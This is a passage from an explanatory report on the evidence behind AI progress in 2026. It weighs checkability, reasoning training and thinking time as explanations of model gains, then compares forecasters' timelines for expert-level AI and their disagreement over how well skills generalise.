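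Models might also be good at programming and mathematics because developers have concentrated on them. Checkability might then matter mainly because it attracts that effort. To separate the effects of effort and checkability, researchers would have to keep the task the same and change only how easily it can be checked.

Jaffe and Sherburn came close to this in a small experiment. On four of their tasks, they hid the scoring rules from the model, since real research often has no clear measure of success. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experiment suggests that models depend on a clear score, but the researchers didn't test people without the scoring rules, so it doesn't show whether models depend on one more than human experts do.

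Whether models can beat experts also depends on whether the task requires something new. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Many combined or modified existing methods, but none contained a newly invented component. The human experts' submissions didn't either, so good use of known techniques was enough to win, though it is not enough on tests like InnovationEval. Yet the mathematical results show that AI systems can find something new, at least when they have a reliable way to check whether they have succeeded.

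### How much credit belongs to reasoning training

None of these results shows by itself that reasoning training took a model past human experts, because base models and tools also improved and thinking time increased during the same period.

Developers have disclosed little that would help separate these causes. For its mathematics release, OpenAI published ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the compute used on answers, and the number of problems attempted. The announcement identifies the model only as the internal frontier model that also produced the Navier–Stokes proof. It doesn't describe the problems the model trained on, the rewards it received or how much reinforcement learning it underwent. Accounts of Anthropic's solution to the invariant subspace problem likewise attribute it to an internal model without explaining how that model was trained.

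DeepMind has described how it trained AlphaProof, but that system dates from 2024. Its success makes it plausible that large-scale reinforcement learning with a proof checker contributed to the 2026 results, but it isn't evidence of what OpenAI or Anthropic did.

Companies also have commercial reasons to keep their methods secret. When METR studied the pace of research at Anthropic, the company described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Details of a successful training method fit that description.

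Thinking time is easier for outsiders to study, because they can change it without retraining the model. Jaffe and Sherburn found that Opus 5.0 planned experiments better when it used more tokens. They then made it write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments, unless the running experiment finished sooner. This raised its efficiency by an estimated 38%, or about six weeks of progress at the recent rate, although the confidence interval included no improvement. Thinking longer can therefore explain some of the difference between two systems, but nothing in their test suggests that it could explain most of the progress since 2023.

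BenchFlow's experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of training. The company trained GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight Chinese model, with reinforcement learning on research tasks written by physicists. The model's score on FrontierPhysics rose from 1.5% to 7.1%, and it also improved on tests of programming and other sciences. Five of the six additional science tasks it solved were outside physics, which is some evidence that skills transfer between subjects.

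The comparison is still imperfect. The trained model had three times the benchmark's normal time limit, and the original model's score came from another organisation's tests. The 7.1% is only four of 56 projects, so one more or one fewer success would noticeably change the result. Above all, the trained model scored far below Fable 5.2. The comparison shows that this kind of training can help, but it doesn't show that training can take a model past physicists.

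Recall from pretraining can also be mistaken for reasoning. GPT-6 Astra would have looked like a better inventor than GPT-5.6 Sol on InnovationEval if Epoch AI had not examined its work and found traces of SDPO. This is a smaller concern for proofs of open problems, because the pretraining data contained no full solution to memorise.

### How forecasters read the record

Forecasters who look at this evidence disagree by decades. Some of the difference comes from what they are forecasting:

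| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | "Minimal AGI" | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, co-founder of DeepMind | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years of October 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | Better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel | Better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 |
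| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | Median of 2047 |

Legg's figure, which he calls provisional, comes from a November report by Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. His milestone is the least demanding in the table, since he uses "minimal AGI" for a system that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can. Hassabis proposes a much harder test. According to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity. Zahavy says language models can't make that kind of discovery.

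The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the fastest progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers if it could keep only one of the two.

Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it did historically, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Simple extrapolations of several trends give dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028.

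This is a serious argument, but it depends on an estimate that few people can check because of Anthropic's redactions. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The AI Futures Project also published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors. The failures on InnovationEval and on the two unpublished papers count against a date as early as 2027, although the models tested were from the first half and middle of the year.

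The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. Its milestone requires success in every mainly non-physical occupation, so one that is hard to automate could delay it for years. The medians also assume that the milestone is reached this century. These details can't explain the whole disagreement, because the AI Futures Project sees a large chance of reaching a milestone at least roughly as demanding before 2028. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% on freelance projects and before the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Its forecasts are therefore a poor guide to what the same people would predict now.

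The forecasters also disagree about whether skills learned on checkable tasks will carry over to other work. In September, Patel (2026) asked three researchers for the most likely technical reason superintelligence might not have transformed the world by 2036 (*AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*).

- Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, suggested that models might become extremely good at everything people turn into a benchmark or a training task and still struggle outside them. He considers this unlikely because reinforcement learning already produces some generalisation.
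- John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, said that progress could keep running into whatever models do worst, such as judgment or checking their own work. Each new model impresses people until they find its weaknesses. A researcher whose model writes far more code doesn't become 100 times as productive.
- Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, raised the possibility that today's combination of language models and reinforcement learning is far from the best way to build a learning machine. An AI that only slightly outperforms human researchers might then find it hard to reach something much better.

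Schulman's explanation fits the 2026 record best. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were good at engineering, but their weak judgment spoiled the whole project. In METR's tests, models that matched skilled programmers couldn't design a useful evaluation. When a project depends on a series of tasks like these, it can fail because of the one the model does worst, however well it does the others. But models have been improving at their weakest tasks too, so his explanation is more a reason to expect delay than to expect progress to stop.

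In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They describe a "growing chasm" between performance on checkable and open-ended tasks, and argue that AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on capability.

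The gap is real, and Naam says the difference between OpenAI's internal results and the extrapolations widened between June and October. It is less clear that the gap is growing everywhere. The best freelance score more than doubled between July and November, even though freelance work has no automatic check. If such scores keep rising, the case for early dates will become much stronger. If they level off while mathematical results keep coming, Millidge's unlikely scenario will look more plausible.
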